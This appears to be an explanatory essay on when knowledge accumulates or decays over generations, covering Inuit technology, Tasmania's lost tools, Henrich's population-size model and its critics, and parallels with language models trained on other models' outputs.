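# When knowledge improves or decays over generations: evidence from human culture and from AI trained on its own outputs

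## What it means for knowledge to accumulate

Cumulative culture is knowledge that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until it exceeds what any one of them could have invented alone. Anthropologists and biologists use the idea to explain how humans, with much the same brain everywhere, came to live in deserts, in rainforests and on sea ice. Accumulation can also fail, and some peoples have lost skills they badly needed. Whether knowledge improves or decays over generations is now also a question for artificial intelligence (AI), because companies train new models partly on text that earlier models generated.

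*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes how the Central Inuit of Arctic Canada lived through winter months that average between −25 and −35 °C, in a country without trees. They made parkas from caribou killed in autumn, when the fur has the right thickness. Women sewed waterproof boots with a double stitch, using bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread. Soapstone lamps burning seal fat heated snow houses to between 10 and 20 °C while the walls stayed near freezing. The Inuit had only driftwood, horn and antler for bows, and these withstand squeezing better than stretching, so they lashed a web of sinew along the side that stretches.

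Sir John Franklin's expedition of 1845 comes close to a test of whether capable people can work such things out for themselves. Ice trapped his two ships at King William Island, where the Netsilik, a Central Inuit people, had lived for almost a thousand years. Every man died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived with his crew. The comparison is imperfect because Franklin had more than a hundred men to feed and Amundsen had six, and because tinned food may have given Franklin's crew lead poisoning. Still, Franklin's men did not learn the Netsilik's skills in two years, even though their survival was at stake.

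Such knowledge can also vanish. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland went without kayaks and bows for about forty years in the nineteenth century, although they remembered that such things existed.

The children of both peoples learned from adults who had themselves learned from adults, as people in every culture do after the first generation. Learning from the output of one's own kind therefore cannot by itself cause decay, or no toolkit would have outlived its inventors. But an Inuit boy who copied his uncle's bow also hunted caribou with it and found out whether it worked. Humans have always learned from the world as well as from each other, so their history cannot show that learning only from each other's output would be harmless.

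### Four criteria and a stronger claim

Researchers have used the term "cumulative culture" so loosely that some have found it in pigeons and others have denied that it matters much in people. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reviewed the definitions and identified four core criteria: someone produces a new or modified behaviour, others acquire it by social learning, the behaviour improves performance on some measure, and the cycle repeats, producing further improvement.

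Each criterion rules something out. Knowledge stays the same if nobody changes it, and a change is lost with its inventor if nobody copies it. First names spread by copying and change constantly, but no name works better than another, and the changes fit what random copying would produce. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the tradition doesn't develop any further.

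Homing pigeons meet all four criteria. In an experiment by Sasaki and Biro that Mesoudi and Thornton describe, one bird learned a route home over 12 flights and then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. The experimenters then replaced the more experienced bird with another naive one, and continued this way for five "generations". By the end, the birds in these chains flew shorter routes than lone birds or unchanging pairs that had flown the same course repeatedly.

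A pigeon's route can improve only until it reaches its best possible form, but human technology has no apparent limit. Mesoudi and Thornton explain this difference with a set of extended criteria, so far found only in humans. Some skills depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic. Traditions branch, and people recombine the branches. People also find new uses for old devices, as when shipbuilders hung rudders on iron hinges that smiths had developed for castle and cathedral doors. New products create new goals, as the automobile did for makers of rubber tyres. *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena* instead distinguishes between refining techniques that exploit a given set of natural phenomena and discovering further phenomena to exploit.

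Cumulative culture is often said to require a result that no one person could invent. Mesoudi and Thornton treat this requirement as a consequence of the extended criteria. It is hard to test because every adult who takes part in an experiment has already spent a lifetime learning from other people. But the Inuit case is about this requirement, and cumulative culture in the full sense includes it. A lineage of learners could meet the four core criteria on a single task, and even reach the optimum, without coming close to a result that one person could not invent.

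### How a population keeps a gain

The development of the kayak keel in West Greenland shows how copying, accident and small changes can together produce a useful invention. Hunters there could not shoot from a kayak because it veered off course while they picked up and aimed the gun. In 1824, as Boyd and colleagues recount, a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer fastened a half-submerged wooden plate to his stern, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to break, but younger hunters copied it, perhaps because of Reimer's standing. Their versions were crude, and out of embarrassment they hid them below the waterline, where they worked. Over the next fifty years, small changes turned the device into the modern kayak keel.

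The younger hunters practised *selective copying*, choosing whom to copy by signs of success. This can work even when the copier doesn't understand why something succeeds. A hunter who sees that his uncle's bow shoots farther may copy its thickness, its taper and its sinew plaiting even though only the plaiting matters, and he will still get the better bow. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews laboratory experiments in which solutions improved over successive groups of participants who had no accurate idea why the solutions worked, provided that the participants copied the successful ones.

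*Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* defines *transmission fidelity* as the degree to which information survives social learning, and links it to language, teaching and other means of communication. High fidelity makes a *ratchet* possible. Named after a toothed wheel that turns only one way, a cultural ratchet means that people keep a gain once they have made it, so later learners can start from it. But poor copying also contributed to the Greenland keel, since a perfect copy of Reimer's plate would have sat only partly under the water. Copying errors supply variation, which helps only where something sorts the lucky errors from the rest.

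An *environmental test* checks an idea or product by its results in the world, whatever its makers believe about it. In Greenland, the test was how the kayak handled at sea, and it held its course even though Reimer's imitators thought they were hiding an embarrassment. Popularity is no substitute for such a test. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give a genetic example in *The cultural evolution of technology*. On the Micronesian island of Pingelap, a gene for a severe vision disorder spread to roughly 30% of the population. It spread because members of a chiefly family carried it, and their rank helped them survive the aftermath of a typhoon in the 1700s. Judging whether a tool or a gene is good therefore requires a measure of its function that is separate from how many copies exist.

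The *effective population* is the number of people whose knowledge a learner can draw on. An Inuit hunter might take the design of his bow from the best bowyer in his community and the plaiting from a hunter in the next one. He could then make a better bow than anyone had before without inventing anything. The effective population can be much smaller than the head count. In a town of ten thousand where everyone learned bow-making from the same teacher, it is close to one for that skill. In the experiments that *Trade-offs* reviews, knowledge was more likely to accumulate in larger groups and in partly connected ones.

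### Improvement, stability and drift

A practice passed down over generations may become more effective, stay the same, or drift towards whatever learners find easy. Observers can confuse these outcomes, especially improvement and drift.

Smith (2025), in *Iterated Learning*, attributes the drift to learners' existing biases. Iterated learning is learning from someone who learned in the same way. Each learner has a *prior*, a tendency to believe or produce certain things before seeing any data, and uses it to fill gaps or resolve doubts. The next learner receives the adjusted version and adjusts it again. In both models and experiments, such chains converge on systems that reflect the learners' biases, so what is easy to learn spreads.

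Whether that is an improvement depends on the measure of performance. For a language it partly is, since a language that children cannot learn is useless, and Mesoudi and Thornton count convergence on learnable forms under their core criteria. But a simpler harpoon, though easier to copy, may let the seal escape. Ease of learning is a poor measure for anything that has to work outside the learner's head. Smith notes that even languages are under a second pressure, because speakers must also make themselves understood.

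Stability can mean that a community is keeping a good design, and long pauses between improvements are normal. The heavier, flat-backed American felling axe, for example, took at least a century to develop and spread. But in a changing world, even perfect copying does damage. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss: degraded copies of knowledge that still holds, and exact copies of knowledge that no longer does.

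### How language models learn, and from whom

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. At the start of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The training program looks up the token that actually came next and computes a penalty, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous quantity of text. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) gives a figure of more than 10 trillion tokens.

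The penalty measures agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true. In terms of cultural evolution, this first stage rewards faithful transmission but does not itself test what is transmitted against the environment.

Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, something scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores may come from human raters, from another model, or from a program that runs code the model has written to see whether it works. A rater, model or program used to select which outputs are correct or good enough to keep for training is called a *verifier*. Running the code is an environmental test in a fairly strict sense. A rater's approval may not be, since people can prefer an answer that merely sounds right.

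One model's output reaches the next in several ways. The least deliberate is through the web, where people publish AI-written text and developers collect it along with everything else. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* describes this loop. Developers also produce *synthetic data* on purpose, by having a model write text for training. Anthropic reports using synthetic text and images for Claude Opus 5, some of them from its own models that it never released commercially. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a model of 600 million weights that learned from synthetic text alone. That text still depended on human writing, because the developers built it from a collection of 50,000 Wikipedia articles. In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a particular "teacher" model, often a larger one.

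### Model generations and human generations

In July 2024, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy in models that learn repeatedly from model output. That September, Kenny Smith, Simon Kirby, Shangmin Guo and Thomas Griffiths replied with a letter in *Nature*, *AI model collapse might be prevented by studying human language transmission* (2024). Successive language models form a chain of learners, as do the people who pass on a language. Smith and Kirby had studied for years how languages change as learners pass them on, and Griffiths had worked out the mathematics of such chains.

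Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, match model training to cultural evolution step by step. A model trained on data set *n* is generation *n*. Its output becomes data set *n* + 1, which trains the next model, and the network's built-in tendencies correspond to the human prior. They call this a structural correspondence and do not claim mathematical equivalence, which seems right, because a model generation differs from a human one in ways that could help or hurt.

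One difference is that a developer can copy a model's weights exactly, while a pupil has to rebuild a skill from what the teacher does. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as configurations of one model with identical weights. A developer can also store an old model indefinitely, whereas a craft is lost when its last practitioner dies. But copying weights only preserves a model and does not improve it. A successor with a different design generally has to learn from data again, which brings back the kind of losses that occur between teacher and pupil. In experiments with small models, Le found that a new model that started from its predecessor's weights retained more knowledge in a fixed world and more outdated facts in a changing one.

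Developers also control what their models learn from more than any parent can. Anthropic reports that it removed duplicates from the training data for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 and used classification to clean and filter it. This is selective copying, but the developer does the selecting instead of the learner. Its value depends on what the filter detects. A filter that keeps correct proofs adds information that the earlier model may have lacked, while one that keeps typical-looking text may only favour what was already common.

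Human innovations come from many people with different experience, while a handful of companies train the most widely used AI models. *Technohybridism* (2026), which models how AI changes the language of a society, treats machine-made variation as correlated at its source, unlike the dispersed inventions of people. The relevant count can also be of data rather than models. In the equations of *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026), the "population" is the sample of data from which a new model learns. If a rare fact is missing from that sample, the new model cannot learn it, however many copies of the old model are running. A million conversations with copies of one model may therefore amount to a very small effective population.

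## Mathematical models of cultural gain and loss

Jens Reimer's imitators copied his plate badly and ended up with a better kayak, but most copying errors make the result worse. Researchers have built mathematical models to work out when a population can gain skill even though most learners do worse than the person they copy. These models can show which conditions are enough to produce improvement or decay, and how much each one matters, but they cannot establish what happened in a real society.

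The best-known model concerns the number of people who learn from one another. Henrich built it in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) to explain how the people of Tasmania could have lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia.

### Copying the best of *N* people

Henrich models a population of *N* people, each with some level *z* of a skill such as making fishhooks. In every generation, each newcomer tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most end up less skilled than that person, but a few end up better. The most common result is α below that person's skill level, and individual results vary around it with a spread β because people misremember, guess and experiment.

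Henrich models the scatter among copies with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail that statisticians use for extremes such as a year's worst flood. The curve peaks α below the teacher, and its average lies 0.577β above that peak, where β measures the spread. The average copy therefore falls short of the teacher by α − 0.577β.

The change in average skill from one generation to the next, Δz, then has two parts. One comes from the choice of teacher. If the curve of skill peaks at *a*, the chance that any one person's skill lies below some level *x* is exp(−e^(−(x − a)/β)). The chance that all *N* people lie below *x* is that number raised to the power *N*, which works out as the same curve moved up by β ln *N*. On average, then, the best of *N* people stands β ln *N* above the mean. The other part is the loss in copying, −α + 0.577β. Together they give

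Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

Average skill rises if *N* is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577) and falls if *N* is smaller. The harder a skill is to copy, the larger α is relative to β.

| Difficulty of the skill | Change per generation, *N* = 800 | Change per generation, *N* = 4,000 | *N* needed to avoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 6β | +1.26β | +2.87β | about 230 |
| α = 8β | −0.74β | +0.87β | about 1,670 |
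| α = 9β | −1.74β | −0.13β | about 4,550 |

Henrich estimates that Tasmania had 800 learners for a given craft, out of about 4,000 inhabitants, after excluding children, people too old to take up new practices, and the sex that did not practise the craft. If a population of learners shrank from 4,000 to 800, a skill with α = 8β would go from improving slowly to declining, while an easier one would keep improving, but more slowly. A gifted person might reinvent the lost technique, but it would not last, because the next generation's copies would start to get worse again.

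Because population size enters the model as a logarithm, doubling the population adds 0.69β per generation, whether it grows from 100 to 200 or from 10,000 to 20,000. Raising α by β multiplies the population needed by about 2.7. Small differences in how hard a skill is to learn can therefore outweigh large differences in population size.

Both α, the average shortfall in copying, and β, the scatter among copies, are kinds of copying error, but they have opposite effects. With 800 learners and α fixed at 8 units, the population loses 0.74 units of skill per generation if β is 1 unit and gains 0.71 if β is 1.2. With no scatter, every learner would fall short by the same amount, and a population of any size would lose skill. As with the Greenland keel, scatter helps only if learners can pick out the copies that turned out better by chance.

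In Mesoudi's programming tutorial *Model 9*, a simulation with α = 30 and β = 15 produces steady gains in skill with 100 people and steady losses with only one. By the formula, five people would be enough for gains. The tutorial also points out that skill in this model rises or falls forever, which no real skill does. The direction of change is therefore more informative than the amount.

### The dispute over who copies whom

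Critics have questioned both the shape of the scatter and the rule that everyone copies the best. Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, replaced the Gumbel curve with a normal distribution, or bell curve. Larger populations still sustained harder skills, but size mattered less. When a population grows from 800 to 4,000, its best member goes from about 3.2 to about 3.6 standard deviations above the average on a normal curve, compared with about 5.2 to 6.5 on a Gumbel curve. So with a normal curve, it takes a bigger fall in population to explain the same loss of skill.

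Fieldwork is needed to determine which curve is right. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a 2016 reply to critics by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, cites Adrian Bell's study of women in Tonga who were learning an unfamiliar weaving technique. The women's skills followed a Gumbel curve. Bell also estimated α and β, and found that losses were plausible if the instructors were not skilled enough.

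The assumption that learners copy the best teacher is more contentious. Henrich defends it as deliberately generous, because if skill decays even when everyone finds the best teacher, it should decay even more when they don't. Vaesen accepts this defense for explaining losses, but the assumption is too generous for explaining gains, because it builds in the selection that makes large populations useful.

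In 2009, Adam Powell, Stephen Shennan and Mark Thomas had adapted the model to explain cultural gains, in this case the spread of new tools and art in the Upper Palaeolithic. In their version, a child learns from a parent and may then learn from a more skilled adult, preferring the most skilled. Vaesen reran the model with other preferences and found that population size made no difference when learners favoured the most common level of skill, and mattered only in very small populations when they picked the second teacher at random. Even under the original rule, 250 people could sustain a skill about as difficult as 1,000 people could.

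In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Vaesen, Collard and colleagues used these results to argue against Henrich's model too. They added simulations in which children copied only their parents, and again found no link between population size and skill. They also cited several field studies in which people in small-scale societies learned mainly from their parents.

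In their reply, Henrich and colleagues argue that people learn in two stages and that surveys often capture only the first. The Aka of the Congo Basin told researchers that they had learned most skills from the parent of their own sex. Yet Aka boys learn to hunt from great elephant hunters, and the Aka have recently adopted the crossbow, which they could not have done by copying parents alone. Khanty men in Siberia learn their basic ski design from their fathers and then modify it, partly by copying others. Population size can matter in the second stage even if learners are lazy, because someone who will copy only a person 20% better than their mother is more likely to meet one in a larger group.

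McElreath and Strimling, in *When Natural Selection Favors Imitation of Parents*, call the evidence that parents serve as cultural models ambiguous. But people can't learn only by copying their parents, since a population that did so could not improve anything without individual invention. The two-stage account is more plausible. It still doesn't support a strong effect of population size, because Vaesen found that the effect levelled off at around 250 people in a two-stage model.

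### If parents' skills also decline in copying

Henrich had already considered a mixture in which a share *p* of learners copy the best person and the rest copy their parents. The formula for this case is

Δz = *p*[−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)].

Because *p* only multiplies the whole expression, parental copying slows the change but does not move the threshold. Henrich concluded that even a large amount of parental copying does not change the result, and the 2016 reply repeats this conclusion.

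That conclusion depends on the implicit assumption that the shortfall α applies only to the share *p*, so children who copy their parents are, on average, as skilled as their parents. This seems implausible, because a difficult bow should be no easier to copy from a father than from the best bowyer in the village.

If both kinds of copying lose skill at the same rate, average skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + *p* ln *N*) in the first generation. With α = 8β, *N* = 4,000 and half of the learners copying their parents, average skill drops by about 3.3β, whereas Henrich's formula gives a gain of 0.44β. The drop does not continue at that pace, because families that keep copying their own parents fall further behind, which widens the spread of skill and increases the gain for learners who switch to copying the best person. In the long run, almost everyone with a real chance of beating the current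 best person copied that person, and there are *pN* of these learners. Average skill therefore keeps rising only if *pN* exceeds the old threshold.

Learning from parents makes losses easier to explain and gains harder, because it raises the population needed. For the skill with α = 8β, that population grows from about 1,670 to about 3,350 when half of the learners copy their parents, and to about 8,400 when 80% do. Some of the field studies that Henrich cites put the parental share for craft skills at 70 to 80%.

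### What counts as complex

Henrich's model describes skill. To apply it to tools, Henrich treats complex technologies as hard to copy and assumes that a population that can no longer sustain one will fall back on something simpler. Vaesen and colleagues object that people have other options. A group that used to catch 100 fish a day with nets and now catches 90 might practise more, trade, store food or accept the smaller catch. Henrich and colleagues answer that technology often fails all at once. People who forget how to make bowstrings have no working bows, rather than bows that are 10% worse, and their knowledge of arrows becomes useless.

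The economist Herbert Simon defined complexity differently, by how much something's parts depend on one another. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, simulated technologies that were complex in this sense. Each technology was a string of up to 50 parts, each of which could take two forms. How well a part worked depended on its own form and the forms of a set number of other parts. Populations of 10 and of 500 copied these strings for 100 generations.

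When learners chose teachers in proportion to their success, the larger population did better with simple technologies but lost its advantage with highly interdependent ones, where in some cases 10,000 people did no better than 10. If each of 50 parts has a 1% chance of a copying mistake, 39.5% of copies contain at least one. When nearly every part affects the others, a single mistake can undo the whole achievement. The best teachers were also barely more successful than the rest. When learners could always identify the single best teacher, the larger population kept its advantage in most settings.

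Henrich and colleagues object that much of the simulation used error rates so high that learners were in effect drawing designs at random. That does not apply to the 1% case, where a copy contains half a mistake on average. They also object that the simulation does not explain how a technology that a single mistake can ruin would have arisen, which applies even at 1%. Real tools presumably have some parts that tolerate error and some that do not. For the fragile parts, scatter is much less useful than Henrich's equation implies.

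### More teachers and more faithful copies

Some knowledge is all-or-nothing, such as knowing which plant brings down a fever. A small group can lose such knowledge by chance, as when the few people who have it die before teaching it to anyone. In Henrich's example, eight of ten adults make barbed spears. Of twenty children, about sixteen should learn to do the same, but by chance only eight might. Henrich doubts that chance alone explains lasting losses, because it would not affect the hardest skills more than others and because people could reinvent what they had lost.

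Enquist, Strimling and colleagues (2010), in *One cultural parent makes no culture*, studied how a hard-to-learn trait spreads when learners have different numbers of people to learn from. To see why the number matters, suppose that a learner with one knowledgeable teacher picks up a practice 90% of the time. If everyone has a single teacher and nobody reinvents the practice, the share of people who know it shrinks by a tenth each generation, and only 12% of the original share remains after twenty generations. If each learner instead has two teachers, chosen at random, either of whom may pass the practice on, the share settles at about 99%. In general, a rare practice can spread if the number of teachers multiplied by the chance of success with each is greater than one. If each teacher succeeds only 40% of the time, learners need at least three teachers for the practice to spread.

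When people learn from several teachers, the extra teachers help preserve knowledge that might otherwise be lost, and learners don't have to judge who is best. A large population gets little of this protection if each member learns from only one person. Henrich and colleagues describe a model by Yutaka Kobayashi and Kenichi Aoki in which the number of teachers per learner and the total population each affect how much culture accumulates.

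Better copying protects knowledge too. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, compared the effects of copying fidelity and three sources of novelty: inventing new traits, modifying existing ones and combining them. Fidelity had the most influence. Combination mattered more than modification, and new inventions appeared unimportant.

Better retention can increase a group's stock of practices more than faster invention does. Suppose a group produces one new practice per generation and each existing practice has a 90% chance of surviving to the next. The group will end up with about 10 practices. Doubling the rate of invention gives 20, while raising the survival rate to 99% gives 100. Ten practices can form 45 pairs and 100 can form 4,950, so better retention also creates many more opportunities to combine practices. *Trade-offs,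 control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews laboratory studies that are consistent with the importance of retention, with more accumulation when participants could teach or use language.

Culture may need more faithful copying to accumulate when social learning starts out rare. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018) simulated brains and culture evolving together. In the simulation, cumulative culture required a copying fidelity above about 0.85 where social learning was already common, and nearly 1 where most individuals began by learning alone. The modellers deliberately made conditions hard for social learning, which may exaggerate both figures.

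Fidelity is valuable even though Henrich found that scatter helps. A teacher who corrects a pupil's usual mistakes lowers α, which is always good. If the teacher also lowers β, the scatter, this protects what the group already knows but leaves fewer lucky errors to build on.

### When learning becomes more expensive

If knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn than the one before. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, modelled accumulation when knowledge becomes harder to learn as it grows more complex. In the model, accumulation reaches an upper limit, where learners spend so much time and effort catching up that they cannot add anything.

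Henrich's equation has a similar limit if α rises with skill. Growth stops when α/β reaches 0.577 + ln *N*, which is about 7.3 for 800 people and 9.6 for 8,000, so a tenfold increase in population raises that value by only 2.3. Larger populations still reached greater complexity in Mesoudi's simulations, whether learners picked out effective traits or copied the person with the best overall set.

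A population with good teachers and good judgement may therefore stop improving because it has reached the limit of what one lifetime allows. Losing a trait may also be sensible. In the 2014 simulation study *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, large or connected populations generally held fewer useful traits when learning took effort, and some traits that were hard to learn may have vanished because they were not worth the effort. Under the strongest selection, however, interacting groups ended up with more traits when learning took effort than when it took none, which surprised the modellers.

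### Copying without checking

Even easy and accurate copying may not benefit a population if the world changes and nobody checks whether what they copy is still right. The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed this in 1988 with a model in which some people always work things out for themselves and the rest always copy someone at random.

Suppose that the right behaviour is worth 1, that people who work it out for themselves lose 0.4 in doing so, and that people who copy lose nothing. In one generation out of ten, the environment changes and makes all the old behaviour useless. People who learn for themselves always end up with 0.6. A lone copier among them averages 0.9, so copiers multiply. As they do, they increasingly copy one another, and outdated behaviour lingers after each change. Once copiers make up five-sixths of the population, they also average 0.6 and no longer have an advantage.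 Everyone is then no better off than if nobody had copied. If everyone copied, their behaviour would become useless at the first change and stay that way.

*Model 18*, a programming tutorial that recreates the argument, explains that the result became known as Rogers's paradox because it contradicts the common claim that social learning is on average adaptive for individuals and species. Part of the paradox comes from the artificial assumption that each organism learns either only on its own or only from others. *Rogers paradox a solution* points out that most organisms that can learn on their own can also learn from others.

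*Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) added a third type of learner, who copies first and learns individually if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. In the example above, a population of critical learners would lose the 0.4 only when the environment had changed. If noticing a failure carried no penalty, they would average 0.96. In the 2007 model, critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats pure individual learning. Once established, it resists invasion by the other strategies unless copying is very unfaithful, the environment is highly variable or social learning carries a much larger penalty than individual learning.

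The critical learner checks behaviour with a simple test against the environment. Truskanov and Prat, in *Cultural transmission in an ever-changing world*, likewise argue that when conditions vary, learners who combine copying with trial and error may preserve a behaviour more reliably than precise imitators. But behaviour in Rogers's model is either right or wrong, so the model cannot show how much knowledge would accumulate once people do check.

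### When messages between learners lose information

Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, asked how much information must pass between generations for knowledge to build up. In their model, learners estimate how often each of three outcomes occurs, and the true frequencies are 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner inherits a tally from a randomly chosen member of the previous generation, adds one new observation and passes the tally on. With perfect communication, the chain learns as much as a single learner who saw every observation. The researchers limited the number of bits in each message, where one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers.

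After 20 generations, learners who had received less than about 6 bits were worse off than a person who started from nothing and made one observation. Those who had received two or three bits did worse than those who had received none. This happens because learners treat whatever they receive as knowledge. At zero bits, the most likely message is a tally of four for each of the three outcomes, which amounts to a fairly firm belief that they are equally common, and one observation can't overturn it.

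Between roughly 7.5 and 10 bits, many chains got worse for a few generations, recovered and then levelled off. Some of the intermediate beliefs they needed to reach a better estimate almost never passed intact from one generation to the next. Above 10 bits, chains improved steadily and did nearly as well as with perfect communication. A modest improvement in communication can therefore be enough to keep a chain learning when it would otherwise stall. These figures are specific to this task, but the same general pattern appeared under other settings.

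Prystawski and colleagues also proved a limit on accuracy that better communication cannot remove. Suppose the truth is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, so identifying it takes 10 bits. Let *I* be the smaller of two totals, in bits: the information learners pass to one another, and the relevant information that enters the chain through the first learner's prior and everyone's observations. The chance that the chain ends with the wrong answer is at least 1 − (*I* + 1)/10, which is 50% if *I* is 4. If the first learner knows nothing relevant and nobody observes anything, the minimum is 90%, regardless of how long the chain is or how accurately learners copy.

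The learners in this model reason ideally, and improving one estimate is a smaller achievement than inventing a kayak. The limit still matters for any chain of learners, because passing knowledge on faithfully cannot add information about the world.

### Conditions on which the models agree

In all of these models, learners keep improving over generations only if they get some information about the world beyond the behaviour they copy. Henrich's learners choose the most skilled teacher, critical learners try out what they have copied, and Prystawski's learners make observations of their own. Prystawski's chains improve even though learners pick their teachers at random, so selective copying is not necessary. But Henrich's critics and defenders agree that if nobody favours better teachers or learns independently, increasing the population does not make it more skilled.

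In all of these models, knowledge declines if copying loses more than each generation adds. A population can prevent this by copying more faithfully, giving learners more teachers or getting better at selecting what to copy, and up to a point, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. In a variant of their model, Prystawski and colleagues found that copying successful people partly compensated for poorer communication. This helps explain why the debate over population size has been so hard to settle. Population size matters most where copying is poor and learners can recognise the best result, and little where either condition is missing.

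The best result is harder to recognise in real life than most of these models assume. In an appendix, Henrich considers learners who cannot see skill directly and must choose whom to copy by their success, such as the number of animals a hunter brings home. The benefit of selection is then proportional to how much the skill contributes to success, multiplied by how strongly success attracts imitators. If a skill has almost no visible effect on results, that benefit is close to zero, but copying still causes losses, however many people there are to learn from.

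## Technologies lost by isolated peoples

Henrich's model shows how an isolated population could lose its hardest skills. It assumes that the people who lost them were as capable as anyone else. Researchers use archaeological remains and visitors' written accounts to investigate whether this has ever happened. Besides Tasmania, they often discuss the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland and several Pacific islands. Descendants of these peoples live in all three regions today.

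### Tasmania after the sea rose

People walked to Tasmania from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago, across land that is now under water. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas cut them off. The strait was about 60 km wide at first and is about 200 km wide now, and the sea flooded about 40% of the land on the Tasmanian side. As far as anyone knows, the Tasmanians then met no other people until Europeans began arriving in the eighteenth century.

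By then, according to Henrich, the Tasmanians' toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with one-piece spears, stones and throwing clubs. They had no bone tools, fishhooks, nets, fish traps, barbed spears, spear-throwers, boomerangs or tools with attached handles. In cold weather, Tasmanians tied wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on bare skin, while people on the other side of the strait wore snug cloaks of possum skin.

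Henrich writes that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" these technologies. Nobody can tell which is true for most of the technologies, because wood, skin and fibre rot, and the physical evidence of loss comes from bone.

Tasmanians made bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. From about 8,000 years ago the tools became rarer, cruder and less varied. At Rocky Cape, on the northwest coast, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and fifteen 4,000 years ago. That change alone could mean that people were making more stone tools, but by about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools, and European observers never mentioned any.

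Fish bones disappeared at about the same time. In the 1960s, the archaeologist Rhys Jones dug through ancient heaps of shells and food waste and found plenty of fish in the older layers. Between 8,000 and 5,000 years ago, fish seem to have supplied about 21% of the meat people ate, second only to seals and three times as much as wallabies. By 3,800 years ago there were no fish remains anywhere on the island, though the rest of the diet had hardly changed. European visitors described Tasmanians who were amazed to see the crews haul in huge catches but refused in disgust to eat any. The Tasmanians also refused the Europeans' butter, though they accepted their bread. Henrich suggests that the disgust developed after Tasmanians stopped eating fish, since people tend to be repelled by slimy, strong-smelling food that they have never seen anyone eat.

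Stone tools improved over the same period. They became smaller and finer, and people made them from stone from further away. This is evidence against the general decline that Jones proposed in the 1970s with the phrase "slow strangulation of the mind". Henrich rejects that idea and points out that the model predicts this mixture of losses and improvements.

Jones also suggested that the Tasmanians had forgotten how to make fire. That claim spread widely, although it depended on a few ambiguous historical reports. A later investigation found that at least some groups could probably make fire when Europeans arrived, and Henrich now calls the claim uncertain at best.

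### How much Tasmania lost

In 2016 the same four researchers published two critiques of the Tasmanian case. One was Vaesen and colleagues' attack on Henrich's model. In the other, *The empirical case against the ‘demographic turn’ in Palaeolithic archaeology*, Collard, Vaesen and colleagues (2016) argue that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough.

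Tasmanians stopped making bone points but went on making harder things, including woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and necklaces of pierced shell. They also mined and traded ochre, and they knew many songs, dances and stories, which observers were still recording in the 1830s. If a shortage of learners had caused the losses, the hardest skills should have disappeared first, and canoe building should have been lost before bone points.

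This is a serious objection, but its strength depends on what people used the points for. Wear marks suggest that people used some of the vanished bone tools to make warm clothing, so the lost skill may have been cutting and sewing a fitted garment, which is probably much harder than sharpening a bone. Collard and colleagues interpret the same evidence differently, suggesting that conditions changed and people no longer needed whatever they had made with the points. No clothing from the period survives to settle the matter.

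Vaesen and colleagues also disagree with Henrich about the canoes, which they call seaworthy. Henrich calls them crude canoe-rafts, good only for limited transport, which women pulled along while swimming beside them in cold water or sometimes paddled with sticks. The two descriptions could both be partly right, since a boat can be difficult to build and still perform poorly. Henrich's model depends on how difficult the boat is to learn to build, and on that point the canoes are evidence for the critics.

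Henrich wrote that mainland Aboriginal people had nearly all the Tasmanian tools "plus hundreds of additional specialized tools". Collard and colleagues traced that figure to Jones, who had compared the Tasmanian count with a guess at the combined total for several mainland peoples. They then presented the five Aboriginal toolkits that have been systematically counted. These counts include only tools for getting food, so the Tasmanian figure is 11 instead of 24.

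| People | Tools for getting food | Parts in those tools |
|---|---|---|
| Arrernte | 16 | 42 |
| Pitapita | 15 | 63 |
| Groote Eylandt | 13 | 32 |
| Tasmanians | 11 | 15 |
| Tiwi | 11 | 14 |

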